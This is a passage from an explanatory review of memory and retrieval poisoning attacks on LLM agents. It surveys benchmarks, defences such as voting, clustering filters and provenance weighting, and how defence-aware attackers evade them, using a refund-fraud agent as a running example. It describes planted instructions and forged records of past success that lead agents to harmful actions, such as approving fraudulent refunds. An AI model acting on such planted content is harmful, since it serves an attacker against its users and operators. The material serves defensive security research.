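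| What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: acted on | HERMES: saved | HERMES: acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command to save something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| A command that takes effect after an ordinary user reply | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| A message repeated so that it survives condensing | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| A false fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| A false record of past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
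| A task that produces a faulty procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% |
| Average | 34% | 17% | 67% | 65% |

Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. HERMES saves more freely, condenses sooner, and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw consults its memory only when it calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents that write and retrieve memory more aggressively are easier to exploit. That is plausible, but they compared only two agents, which differ in several ways, so the test can't show which difference matters most.

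Of the six attacks, false records of past success are the most similar to poisoned demonstrations. HERMES saved them much more often than direct commands, but acted on only 35% of those it had saved, the lowest rate of the six. This may be because the agent can weigh a past case against other evidence about what to do, while a saved command leaves less to infer. Repetition, which can affect which answer a model gives, also helped attackers get messages into memory, because an agent condensing a conversation tends to treat a repeated message as important.

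MPBench puts planted email, Slack and web content directly into the input, labelled as untrusted, so its rates could differ from those in a real deployment. Other studies report higher rates. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent misleading emails to five agents running on four models, such as one falsely reporting that a colleague's address had changed. The agents saved about 98% of the planted content and later acted on about 60%. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), GPT-5.5 saved false memories about the user up to 99.8% of the time, and across the models tested, 60–89% of saved memories led to the action the attacker wanted. Both studies mostly test false facts, so they provide little evidence about forged cases.

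Software that detects prompt injection offers only partial protection. The best of the four detectors that Dash and colleagues tested, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of attacks with obvious signs, such as commands, but only 43% of the others, which include false facts and false records. Retraining another detector, PIGuard, on memory attacks raised its detection of the less obvious ones from 18% to 47%. *MemPoison* (Gao et al., 2026) shows that filters checking each record before it is saved admit records that look harmless alone but cause harm when the agent retrieves them together.

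### How long the effect lasts

*MemoryDojo* tracks one piece of planted text through many later tasks. It combines office, travel, banking and messaging tasks into 155 sequences of up to 60 sessions. The attacker adds text to a single tool result, usually in the first session, and does nothing more. The text is an instruction meant to make the agent, for example, send a small payment or recommend a particular hotel, so applying the results to forged cases is an inference.

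The researchers tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna. A-MEM keeps linked notes about each session, Graphiti builds a network of facts, and Mem0 extracts a list of facts. Letta has a searchable archive and a core memory that is always in the agent's input. Memora links short facts to fuller records of the sessions they came from.

The table shows results for sequences that mix all four kinds of task. In one version the memory started empty, and in the other it already held about 50 harmless conversations. The percentages are shares of all tasks after the attack.

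| Memory system | Started empty: text retrieved | Started empty: aim carried out | Already filled: text retrieved | Already filled: aim carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70% | 8.2% | 38% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 13% | 2.7% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 56% | 14.3% | 8% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 38% | 6.4% | 19% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 74% | 8.4% | 44% | 5.3% |

An attack that succeeds in a small share of tasks can still affect many users. When Memora's memory was already filled, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 5.3% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45% of the sequences.

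When the memory started empty, the effect weakened over time in every system except Letta. With Letta, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in about 15% of tasks during the first ten sessions and still did so more than 30 sessions after the attack, probably because the planted text had entered the core memory, which the agent always sees. But Letta did best when the memory was already full. The earlier conversations may have kept the planted text out of the core memory or changed how the system summarised it. Tests that start with an empty memory may therefore exaggerate the danger to an agent that has been working for months.

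An agent may save the planted text but not retrieve it later. Graphiti saved the text in nearly every run, but its search returns short facts about relationships, which often left the text out. An agent may also retrieve the text without acting on it. In sequences with only one kind of task, GPT-5.4-mini with Graphiti retrieved the text in 38% of later tasks and carried out the attacker's aim in 0.3%.

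In the case mentioned earlier, where planted text reached the agent through a link, Memora's search returned 12 facts, none of which contained the text. The system then added seven fuller session records linked to those facts, and one of these records contained the planted text. A filter that checked only the 12 facts would have missed it. *MemoryDojo* gives this as an example and doesn't report how often it happens.

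### Forged records of success

*MemoryGraft* is closer to our refund fraud because it plants false examples of successful work. The planted records show an agent taking unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping checks on data, and present these as approved practice. The researchers put ten of them in a memory with 100 ordinary records, then tried 12 routine data-analysis requests. Of the 48 records that the system retrieved, 23 were planted, so 9% of the memory supplied 48% of the results. The system combined a keyword search with a search by meaning, and a planted record had to rank highly in only one of them to be retrieved.

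The paper concludes that the agent adopts the unsafe shortcuts, but the experiment counted only which records the agent retrieved, not what it did with them. Agents in *MemoryDojo* often retrieved planted text without acting on it, so the 48% shouldn't be read as an attack success rate. The attack also requires the agent to run code it finds in a document. That code builds the poisoned memory, but an agent that runs unknown code has a serious security problem even without a memory.

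An older paper, *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), did measure behaviour, though it gave the attacker more access. The attacker planted false demonstrations directly in the memory stores of a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent. The attack worked only when the user's request contained a trigger phrase. In an average of 81.2% of tests, the agents retrieved only planted demonstrations, so no genuine ones competed with them. When this happened, the agents took the attacker's chosen action 59.4% of the time. The paper's summary gives an average attack success rate above 80%, but that matches the retrieval figure, not the rate of harmful outcomes, which was 62.6%.

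Even that figure may be too high. In one version of the health-records agent, successful retrieval led to the attacker's action only 7.7% of the time, but the reported rate of harmful outcomes was 68.9%. The agent handled only about a third of ordinary requests correctly, so many of those outcomes may have been mistakes unrelated to the attack. The paper gives no rate of harmful outcomes without an attack for comparison.

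The size of the memory mattered here too. The health-records agent originally had just four saved cases, and nearly every attack on it worked, so the researchers added 700 more cases to make the test harder.

### When one record becomes several

Suppose the refund agent retrieves eight cases, seven referrals and one false approval. Under the formula used earlier, with no prior preference, it approves the new request with probability 0.11. If it does, it saves a second approval, which may replace a referral in the next search. The probability rises to 0.20 with two approvals among the eight cases, 0.33 with three, and 0.50 with four.

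The new approvals are accurate records of the agent's own decisions, so they don't look forged. Deleting the original false case would not remove them, and a label showing who wrote them would name the agent.

But the same process also produces accurate records. At first the agent refers 89% of requests, and each referral adds a case against the fraudster. Reuse therefore tends to strengthen whichever action the agent already takes more often, and a single false record usually needs some other advantage to grow into a majority. A rule that saves only completed tasks could provide that advantage. An approval completes a refund immediately, while a referral has to wait for a manager, so the memory could fill up with approvals even if the agent referred most requests.

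*MemoryDojo* tracked whether retrieved poison came from the original records or from ones that the system created or changed later. Averaged across the five memory systems, 28% of the sessions that retrieved poison included at least one later record. The figure rose to 50% after the researchers refined the planted text to strengthen the attack. The benchmark leaves retrieved memories out of what it saves after each session, so the new poison came from the agent's own messages and actions, or from the memory system rewriting its notes. In Graphiti, 18% of the sessions that retrieved the refined poison found only later records, so deleting the original wouldn't have removed the poison they retrieved.

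This shows that poison spreads within memory, but not that the extra records make an agent more likely to follow the poisoned instruction. *MemoryDojo* suggests that they may, because several records can make an instruction look like established practice. The refined text led to more later records and more harmful actions, but a more persuasive text could cause both even if the records don't reinforce each other. A better test would delete the later records after every session in half of the runs and compare the results.

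Two other studies support parts of the idea. *MemIncept* (2026) found that several planted records were much more effective than one, though the attacker supplied them all and designed them to work together. Xiong and colleagues found that agents repeat errors from their own saved work even without an attack. Dash and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in HERMES, which revises its procedures after using them and treats steps that ran without an error as validated, but they didn't measure that loop separately.

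### Evidence from deployed agents

The best evidence of real attempts to change assistants' memories comes from Microsoft (2026), whose security researchers examined "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Some of these buttons open the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, including a hidden request to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, apparently intended to promote the companies' products. The count doesn't show how often an assistant saved the request or changed a recommendation because of it. The prompts also contain instructions, not examples of past work.

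Other evidence shows that products are vulnerable, but not that anyone has attacked them. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes "Memory & Context Poisoning" (ASI06) in its top ten for agents. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of that entry describes the concern as an agent carrying untrusted input into later work. The article's main example is MemoryTrap, a flaw in Claude Code that meant a routine developer task could lead to a lasting prompt injection. Researchers at Cisco found the flaw and demonstrated it.

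Press coverage can make memory poisoning sound more common than the evidence shows. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (2026) and O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026) both draw on a warning from the security company Forcepoint. In Forcepoint's hypothetical example, an assistant reads a travel page and a month later recommends a fake booking service. TechRadar also cites an academic test of the MINJA attack, which got its records saved more than 95% of the time and succeeded more than 70% of the time, but notes that a later paper called the test conditions idealised.

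Dash and colleagues refer to "real-world incidents" involving Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, but the Gemini and Bedrock cases were demonstrations by security researchers. The Microsoft reference appears to be to the study of summary buttons.

None of these sources documents a case in which an outsider planted a false record of past work and a deployed agent later followed it. That is only mildly reassuring, because such an attack would be hard to recognise. A shop whose agent handles refunds, for example, would see a wrongly approved refund and, if it checked the agent's memory, several earlier cases that seemed to justify it.

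## Can voting and filtering protect the answer?

Voting and filtering can protect an answer when the planted documents are few or look different from genuine ones. If each retrieved document gets one vote and enough genuine documents agree, a few planted ones provably can't change the result. But most of these methods ignore who wrote each document, so an attacker who supplies most of the documents wins the vote, and a filter can remove a genuine document that is correct. Most tests use factual questions, so applying their results to demonstrations is an inference.

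### One vote per passage

The best-known voting defence is RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. An ordinary system puts all the retrieved passages into one input, where a planted passage can affect how the model reads the others. RobustRAG has the model answer the question using one passage at a time, then combines the answers. This should weaken attacks like CorruptRAG, which plants text saying the right answer is out of date. The model never reads that text alongside the accurate documents it is meant to discredit.

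When there is a fixed list of possible answers, combining them means counting votes. Suppose the refund agent retrieves seven past cases, all referrals, and gets seven votes for "refer" and none for "approve". Each case that an attacker replaces removes a vote for referral and adds one for approval, so the lead shrinks by two. Three replacements leave referral ahead by 4 to 3, and four reverse the result. If the attacker can replace at most m passages, then:

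lead after the attack ≥ lead before the attack − 2m

The winner is therefore safe if its original lead is greater than 2m. The shop can also apply this rule to the vote it observes. If that vote is 7 to 0 and the shop is confident that at most three cases are forged, it can conclude that the genuine cases would have produced the same winner.

Xiang and colleagues use a slightly different condition, because an attacker who can only add passages pushes out the lowest-ranked ones. They set aside the m lowest-ranked passages, count the votes from the rest, and require a lead greater than m. This condition can be easier to meet. If the lowest-ranked passages are irrelevant and contribute no votes, a lead of four is enough to withstand three planted passages.

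Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG counts how many of the separate answers contain each keyword. The model then writes a final answer from the most common keywords, without seeing the passages again. Another version adds up the probabilities the model gives each possible next word after reading each passage. Each passage can add at most 1 to any word's total, which limits a planted passage's influence.

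Xiang and colleagues tested this on ten passages from Google Search, one of which could be malicious. With two 7-billion-parameter models, they could guarantee a right answer on 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions, whatever the malicious passage contained. When they ran two attacks on the short-answer questions, accuracy was higher, at 51–72%. The attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with 37–97% without the defence. Calculating the guarantee requires clean passages and the right answer, so researchers can calculate it for a test set but can't certify the answer to a new question. The guarantee fell to zero when five of the ten passages could be malicious.

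### What separate reading loses

Some answers need more than one passage. If one page states that the manager of the Leeds shop approves large refunds, and another states that Ana manages the Leeds shop, a model that reads the pages separately may answer "I don't know" both times, because neither page alone shows that Ana approves large refunds. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) criticise RobustRAG in *RAGPart & RAGMask* for assuming that each useful document can answer the question alone and that the search will find enough such documents.

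RobustRAG can process passages in small groups, but one planted passage can spoil a whole group. Ten passages in groups of three give only four votes, so a unanimous result survives one spoiled group but becomes a tie if two are spoiled. In one test, groups of three recovered the seven percentage points of accuracy lost by processing passages one at a time, but the guarantee covered fewer questions. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simpler ones and voting on each, but they haven't tested this.

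Voting on each item separately could work less well for demonstrations than for claims, because a model may need to read many demonstrations together to learn a rule. In the earlier worked example, the probability of following the rule rose to 0.84 when the model read 32 consistent examples together, but the same formula gives 0.05 after one example. Thirty-two separate votes, each based on one example, would therefore nearly always favour the model's prior, and the large majority would make the wrong answer look secure. Voting on single cases makes sense for the refund agent only if one case is enough to make the model choose the same action as the clerk.

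### A guarantee about vectors

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee without having the model answer from each passage separately. The system retrieves eight texts, forms all 56 possible groups of three, and represents each group as a vector, a list of numbers that captures its meaning. For each group, it finds the smallest distance that takes in more than half of the other groups, then picks the group for which that distance is shortest. The model receives a weighted average of the vectors for that group's three texts.

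The method relies on most groups containing no planted text. With one planted text among the eight, 35 of the 56 groups are clean, but with two, only 20 are. The paper describes its main tests as having 20% of the texts poisoned, which for eight texts rounds down to one.

The bound limits how far planted texts can turn the combined vector, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's answer is right. It is also loose. The average limit across the main tests ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or about 48 to 134 degrees, and vectors 90 degrees apart are already unrelated by this measure. Tan and colleagues also have to assume that groups containing a planted text lie clearly apart from most of the clean ones to conclude that the chosen group is clean. That assumption might fail for a forged refund case that differs from a real one only in its outcome.

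The measured results are much stronger than the theory. With one planted text, four kinds of attack, including CorruptRAG, succeeded at most 9% of the time across six models and three datasets. In another test, with four planted texts among 20, slightly fewer than half of the groups of three contained no planted text, but attacks still succeeded at most 2% of the time. The loss in ordinary accuracy depended on the model. On clean Natural Questions, accuracy fell from 61% to 60% for Mistral-7B and from 67% to 53% for Vicuna-7B.

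### Agreement as a warning sign

Voting relies on agreement as evidence that an answer is right, but agreement can also be a sign of an attack when an attacker plants five versions of the same falsehood. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) base their filter, *GuardRAG*, on this idea. It retrieves ten documents instead of five, removes near-duplicates, and groups the rest by similarity. It then scores each group of three or more documents by its size, its relevance to the question and how tightly its documents cluster, and deletes the highest-scoring group.

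In the main test, each question had five planted documents from PoisonedRAG. With the defence, averaged over six models, the attack succeeded on 4.0% of HotpotQA questions, 0.8% of Natural Questions and 8.0% of questions from MS MARCO, a set of search-engine queries. Without a defence, the rates were 23–40% for GPT-4o and 77–87% for the older Llama-2-13B.

Honest documents can also agree closely. When the researchers added paraphrases of correct passages to clean search results, GuardRAG deleted an average of 3.6 documents per question, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. In the refund log, seven referrals written on the same form would make a large, tight and relevant group, so the filter might delete them and leave the planted approval. If the forms were nearly identical, the duplicate check could reduce them to a single referral, which would also remove the honest majority.

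A lone planted document creates the opposite problem, because there is no group to detect. GuardRAG would usually fail to detect even two planted documents, and PRA-RAG's guarantee with eight texts would usually not cover that many.

### Filters at other stages

Filtering can also happen earlier, during the document search. RAGPart splits every document into fragments and averages their vectors in different combinations, so a few planted words have less influence on the document's ranking. RAGMask hides parts of each document in turn and discards any part whose removal sharply lowers the match with the question.

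*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) reranks the passages that a search returns. It randomly drops words from each passage or disables parts of the search model, then measures how steadily the passage matches the question. Text tuned to rank highly often depends on a few fragile features, so ProGRank moves unstable passages down the list.

RAGuard combines the document-removal test described earlier with a search model trained to rank false rewrites of correct documents lower.

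| Defence | Where it acts | Attacks in its tests | Result against an attacker who knew the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGPart and RAGMask | During the search | Four ways of making an irrelevant document match a question | Not tested |
| ProGRank | On the ranking | PoisonedRAG and two other attacks that tune the planted text | Average success of 5% or less |
| GuardRAG | After the search, before the model answers | Two versions of PoisonedRAG, and POISONCRAFT | 23% success |
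| RAGuard | During the search and again while answering | False rewrites of correct documents | Not tested |

The success rates in these papers aren't directly comparable. Pathmanathan and colleagues count an attack as successful when the search returns a planted document, even if the model never repeats its claim. They also acknowledge that their filters can't stop a relevant falsehood such as "The capital of France is Berlin", which matches the question by topic. A forged refund case would match for the same reason. Looking for unnatural text doesn't solve this either, because poisoned documents can look more natural than ordinary ones. In their tests, documents poisoned by paraphrasing scored 74 on a standard measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, while ordinary documents scored 143.

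RAGuard's results vary widely with the attack. Kumar and colleagues report that no attack succeeded against RAGuard in their tests on Natural Questions. But the attacks were weak, succeeding only 3–10% of the time against undefended systems that searched by meaning, and planted at most one document among those retrieved for a question. When Yin and colleagues tested the 2025 version of RAGuard on stronger attacks, the attacks succeeded 30–38% of the time on average, compared with 68–88% without a defence. One likely reason is that PoisonedRAG planted several documents that agreed, so removing any one left the others to support the same answer. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose repeating the removal step, but report no results for doing so. Their filter can also delete the most useful honest document, because removing that document would change the answer too.

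ProGRank did better in the same comparison, with attacks against it succeeding 0–3.3% of the time on average. But it targets attacks that tune their text to the search model, and the researchers don't claim that every planted document is unstable. A fluent forgery written by hand may not have this instability. Accuracy on clean questions rose on Natural Questions but fell from 0.44 to 0.30 on HotpotQA, where the score gives partial credit for overlapping words.

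### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows how a filter works can design documents to avoid it. For GuardRAG, the simplest way is to make the planted documents less alike. Splitting five planted documents into groups of three and two had little effect, and the attack succeeded 6% of the time. A stronger attacker generated 15 candidates, used feedback from the filter, and kept the five that worked best together. This attack succeeded 23% of the time, far below the 77% it reached with no filter but well above the 4.0% in GuardRAG's main result.

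Yin and colleagues' defence-aware attackers did worse, with average success of 1.6–4.9%, depending on the dataset and on whether the stricter or looser of two scoring methods was used. But a better attack than those tested may exist. RobustRAG's guarantee avoids this uncertainty because it covers anything the attacker could write, as long as the number of planted passages stays within the limit.

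### Checking memories against each other

Defences can apply the same approach to an agent's saved records. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one example, A-MemGuard (Wei et al., 2025). For each memory the agent retrieves, A-MemGuard works out what reasoning that memory would lead to. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), it then drops memories whose reasoning differs too much from the consensus and saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson" for later tasks.

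This should work for a refund agent with seven real referrals and one forged approval, because the approval leads to a different decision from the rest. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that add few records but fails against one that floods the memory with consistent forgeries until they become the consensus.

An agent's own saved mistakes can also help build that consensus. Once wrong approvals make up five of the eight cases it retrieves, the check would favour them and drop the three real referrals. The agent might then save a lesson that referring large refunds is a mistake. None of these studies measured that outcome, but it follows from the defence's rule for rejecting cases. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an agent summarises planted material and saves the summary. Because the agent wrote the summary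 itself, a filter that examines only content can't distinguish it from a summary of legitimate material.

A rarely used memory may not contain enough records to compare. The adapted version of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* (2026) skipped the comparison when there was only one record, because a single record has no consensus to differ from. So the first forged case about an unusual kind of refund could escape the check.

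*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports a success rate above 95% for A-MemGuard. But it describes a system that checks memories before saving them, rather than after retrieving them as in the other accounts. The figure is therefore weak evidence for the defence described here.

### When the majority is wrong

The main objection to voting is that an attacker may supply the majority. Xiang and colleagues reply that this is unlikely in web search, where an attacker would have to control most of the top results. That is reasonable for a popular question on a well-run search engine, but less so for a company's document store. PoisonedRAG texts took nearly every place in the results retrieved from the original Natural Questions store, so voting would fail there. They took fewer than one in five in the version with the most added honest evidence,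 where the same voting rule could work well.

The attacker may also need to control fewer than half of the top passages, since irrelevant ones add no votes. When only one or two of the top five support the right answer, as was common on Natural Questions, two forged passages that give the same wrong answer could tie or win the vote.

In GuardRAG's comparison, five of the ten documents were planted. RobustRAG gave no consistent benefit with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 30–37% of the time with it and 23–40% of the time without a defence. With Llama-2-13B, it reduced the attack success rate only from 77–87% to 62–76%. These results are consistent with RobustRAG's guarantee, which doesn't cover five planted documents in ten.

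Xiang and colleagues also argue that if malicious passages outnumber useful ones, even a person couldn't find the right answer from the passages alone. That's true, but a person could look for information outside the passages, such as who wrote them. *ReliabilityRAG*, a later voting method, gives priority to documents it rates as more reliable, so its result depends on how accurate those ratings are.

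Combining the defences might also help, since a filter could remove a large group of forgeries and a vote could then outweigh the one or two that remain. Xiang and colleagues recommend reducing the number of planted passages before voting, but they didn't test a combination. It could fail if the filter removed genuine passages and their votes were lost.

Voting and filtering are worse at protecting correct examples when those examples are in the minority. Suppose the shop changes its policy and a clerk correctly approves a $640 refund. Seven older cases still show referrals, so a vote rejects the new case and a consensus check removes it. If the agent then keeps referring refunds and saving those referrals, new approvals might never become common enough to change its behaviour. This can happen without an attacker or any fake records, because the defence treats the most common practice as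 the current one.

### Reporting the disagreement

A system could sometimes leave the decision to a manager. It could report that four cases support referral and three support approval, and show the manager the cases. The manager would learn more from the vote count than from a bare answer, because a result of 4 to 3 is much less secure than one of 7 to 0.

Under the voting rule, if the shop wants protection against two forged cases, the agent should act only when the winning answer leads by more than four votes, and otherwise ask a manager. If two forgeries turn a vote of 7 to 0 into 5 to 2, the lead is only three, so the agent asks. The attacker causes a delay but doesn't get the refund. The program that counts the votes should apply this rule, because most of the models Schuster and colleagues tested rarely declined on their own.

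This caution also lets an attacker stop the agent from acting on its own. With seven votes and protection against two forgeries, two planted cases are enough. To keep working during such an attack, the agent would need more than eight votes that all agreed before the attack, or more than 4m votes for m forgeries. Tan and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, in which one planted document is meant to make the system refuse to answer. It succeeded at most 8% of the time against their defence.

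For large refunds, asking a manager is usually still the better choice, because a needless referral does little harm. A public question-answering service has no manager to ask, so it might show both answers with their supporting documents. But if five of those documents are copies of one forged case, showing a count of five would make the forgery look better supported than it is.

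## Can a system make provenance count?

A system can use provenance to detect a forgery that looks exactly like a genuine record. But it has to label each record's source correctly when the record arrives, keep the label when an agent summarises the record, and decide how much weight to give each source. Most of the successful tests assumed the labels were correct. In two of them, the defence also excluded accurate information because it came from a low-rated source.

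### What a vote should weigh

Suppose the question is whether the shop refers large refunds or approves them directly, and both answers start out equally likely. Each source reports one answer and is right with probability r. A report is then r/(1−r) times as likely if its answer is right as if it is wrong. When the sources make their errors independently, Bayes' rule multiplies these ratios, so their logarithms add:

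log-odds of "refer" = Σ log(r/(1−r)) over sources reporting "refer" − Σ log(r/(1−r)) over sources reporting "approve"

If each source is weighted by the natural log of its odds of being right, a source that is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Seven of the weaker sources have a combined weight of 2.84 and eight have 3.24, so it takes eight to outvote the stronger one. Their answer then has only a 57% chance of being right. If one author wrote all eight reports by copying the first, they should count as one source, and the stronger source has a 93% chance of being right.

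The formula assumes that someone knows each source's reliability, that it is the same for every question, and that there are only two possible answers. A source that is right half the time gets zero weight, and one that is right less often gets negative weight, so its report counts as evidence for the other answer. An attacker can break the second assumption by answering routine questions accurately and lying about the one they want to influence.

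The same arithmetic shows how much doubt about a record's origin should reduce its weight. Suppose a clerk's records are right 95% of the time, but there is a 20% chance that a particular approval is a forgery, and a forger would write "approve" whatever the shop's policy was. The probability of seeing "approve" is then 0.96 if direct approval is the policy (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2) and 0.24 if it isn't (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2). The ratio is 4, so the record's weight falls from 2.94 to 1.39. If the record were certain to be a forgery, its weight would be zero.

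### Estimating reliability

In practice, r is rarely known. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) estimates it by checking sources against each other. The system queries each source separately with a set of test questions and takes an unweighted vote on each answer. It then scores each source by how often it matched the winning answer, turns the scores into new weights, and repeats the vote until the weights settle. Each source gives one answer per question, so copies within a source count only once.

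Their weights aren't logarithmic. With two possible answers, a source's weight is 2r − 1, so the two sources above get weights of 0.90 and 0.20. Five weak sources would then outvote the strong one, but it should take eight.

In one simulation, each of nine sources was right either 90% or 10% of the time. Plain majority voting got much worse once more than four sources were bad, while the weighted vote held up well. The researchers also tried the method on two politicians and a news account on X, using Google News for the cross-checks. It estimated that 17.5%, 53.9% and 66.0% of their claims were true, compared with 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8% according to fact-checks.

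Hwang and colleagues point out that specialised topics have few references to check against. This would rule the method out for most of the refund log, because nobody outside the shop reports on its refunds. The first round is also an ordinary vote, so an attacker with enough agreeing sources could presumably get good ratings for all of them.

*ReliabilityRAG* uses a document's rank in the search results as the sign of its reliability. Like RobustRAG, it has the model answer from each document alone, but it then uses a second model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. The system finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and the main model reads that group together. If two groups are equally large, the system chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents.

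This version uses rank only to break ties, so four consistent forgeries at the bottom of the results would beat three genuine documents at the top. Another version, for longer lists, gives rank more influence. It draws 20 small samples from 50 documents, with each document 10% less likely to be drawn than the one above it, and looks for the largest consistent group among the answers those samples produce.

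With GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, the first version answered 66.0% of Natural Questions correctly without an attack. One malicious document lowered this to 65.4% when it ranked last and 59.6% when it ranked first. Without a defence, the same attacks lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 41.0% and 31.2% respectively. These attacks used planted instructions, but the paper reports similar trends for false claims. The sampling version also did fairly well when the bottom 20 of the 50 documents were malicious, but this is a weak test because those 20 documents account for under 4% of the draws.

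Rank is a weaker sign of reliability in a company's document store, where it usually reflects only how closely the text matches the question. In a tie, *ReliabilityRAG* could therefore favour a forged document written to match the question.

### Ranking trusted records higher

A system can also use provenance earlier, when it decides which records the model will see. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this in Aegis, an open-source memory system for agents. Aegis adds a record's similarity to the question, multiplied by one weight, to its trust rating, multiplied by another. The user's own conversations have a trust rating of 0.7, and web pages and tool outputs have a rating of zero. Ignoring some smaller terms, an untrusted record outranks a trusted one only if:

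its lead in similarity > 0.7 × trust weight / similarity weight

For each of 120 questions, Karunanidhi planted three short chats that gave a false answer, such as that the user had 15 playlists instead of 20. The chats contained no instructions. Each paired a question with an answer, so they resemble planted demonstrations more than most poisoned documents do. Aegis also screens new records for suspicious content. This screen had caught 83% of planted instructions in another test but blocked none of these 360 chats.

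The table shows the share of questions the agent answered correctly.

| What the memory contained | No trust weight | Default weight | Higher weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| False chats, the only untrusted records | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| False chats and many harmless untrusted records | 31.7% | Not tested | 70.0% |
| No false chats, but the right answers labelled untrusted | 85.8% | Not tested | 4.2% |

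The default weight did almost nothing because it could offset a similarity lead of only 0.175, and the false chats led by 0.32. The higher weight could offset 0.544, which was enough to push most of the false chats down. But it also pushed down legitimate records, and when the right answers had come from an untrusted channel, the agent retrieved none of them for any of the 120 questions. The 70% in the second row is also inflated, because the harmless untrusted records were all irrelevant and removing them made the questions easier.

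Karunanidhi concludes that no value of this weight would work. The arithmetic makes that plausible, but the experiment tried only two values, and a limit just above 0.32 would have stopped the attack in these chats with a smaller penalty on honest records. Karunanidhi instead proposes a quota on how many of the retrieved records can be untrusted, which nobody has tested yet. If the refund agent allowed two in eight and forged approvals filled both places, the earlier formula would give it a 0.20 chance of approving the refund. That is still too high for a payment, but adding more forgeries couldn't raise it.

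### Training a model to discount repetition

Even when the model can see that one source is better, repetition can outweigh the difference. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to resist this using two copies of the model. One copy, the teacher, never changes and always sees two conflicting tables once each. The other, the student, learns to match the teacher's answer both on that input and when one of the tables appears twice:

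loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term preserves the model's source preferences, and the second penalises any change caused by the repeat. The researchers finished training with 200 steps on the first term alone, then tested the model with a prompt to consider the sources.

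The training data attributed the tables to newspapers and named people, while the test used government agencies and social media users. When a government table conflicted with one with no source, training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The preference for the government fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so the model kept 72.5% of it. When the conflicting table came from a social media user, the repetition effect fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points and the preference for the government rose from 3.4 to 9.1. By subtraction, if the user's table appeared twice, the trained model would still favour the government by about two points, whereas the original model would favour the user by about 30.

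This method doesn't depend on finding an instruction, so it could help against forged examples. But Schuster and colleagues tested it on only one small model, with tables of facts. It also teaches the model to discount repeated text in general, and Shao and colleagues found that newer models lose good evidence when they count each source only once. The model also learns to rely on a source label it can't check.

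### Ranking instructions by role

Developers also train models to treat messages differently according to their role. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the "instruction hierarchy", an order of priority for conflicting instructions. System messages come first, then user messages, conversation history and tool outputs.

Early models followed this order poorly. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on 3,538 examples. When a lower-priority instruction conflicted with a higher-priority one, GPT-4o's average score fell from 91.9 to 70.0, and the best open model scored 47.8. When an attacker's instruction appeared in a tool's output, GPT-4o scored 62.5 and Llama-3.1-70B scored 14.

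Models have improved a lot since then. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used extra training to raise GPT-5-Mini's average across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results from an August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI's published safety report. Instructions hidden in content that an agent read succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These rates come from OpenAI's own test environments, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra.

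A low rate here gives the refund shop little reassurance, because a forged past case contains no instruction. Training a model to distrust instructions from tools may not make it doubt the facts they return. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) presented untrusted text as tool output to try to make models give it less authority. This didn't help in general and made attacks more successful on one task. The paper suggests that models may learn to rely on tools because search results and program outputs are usually right in training.

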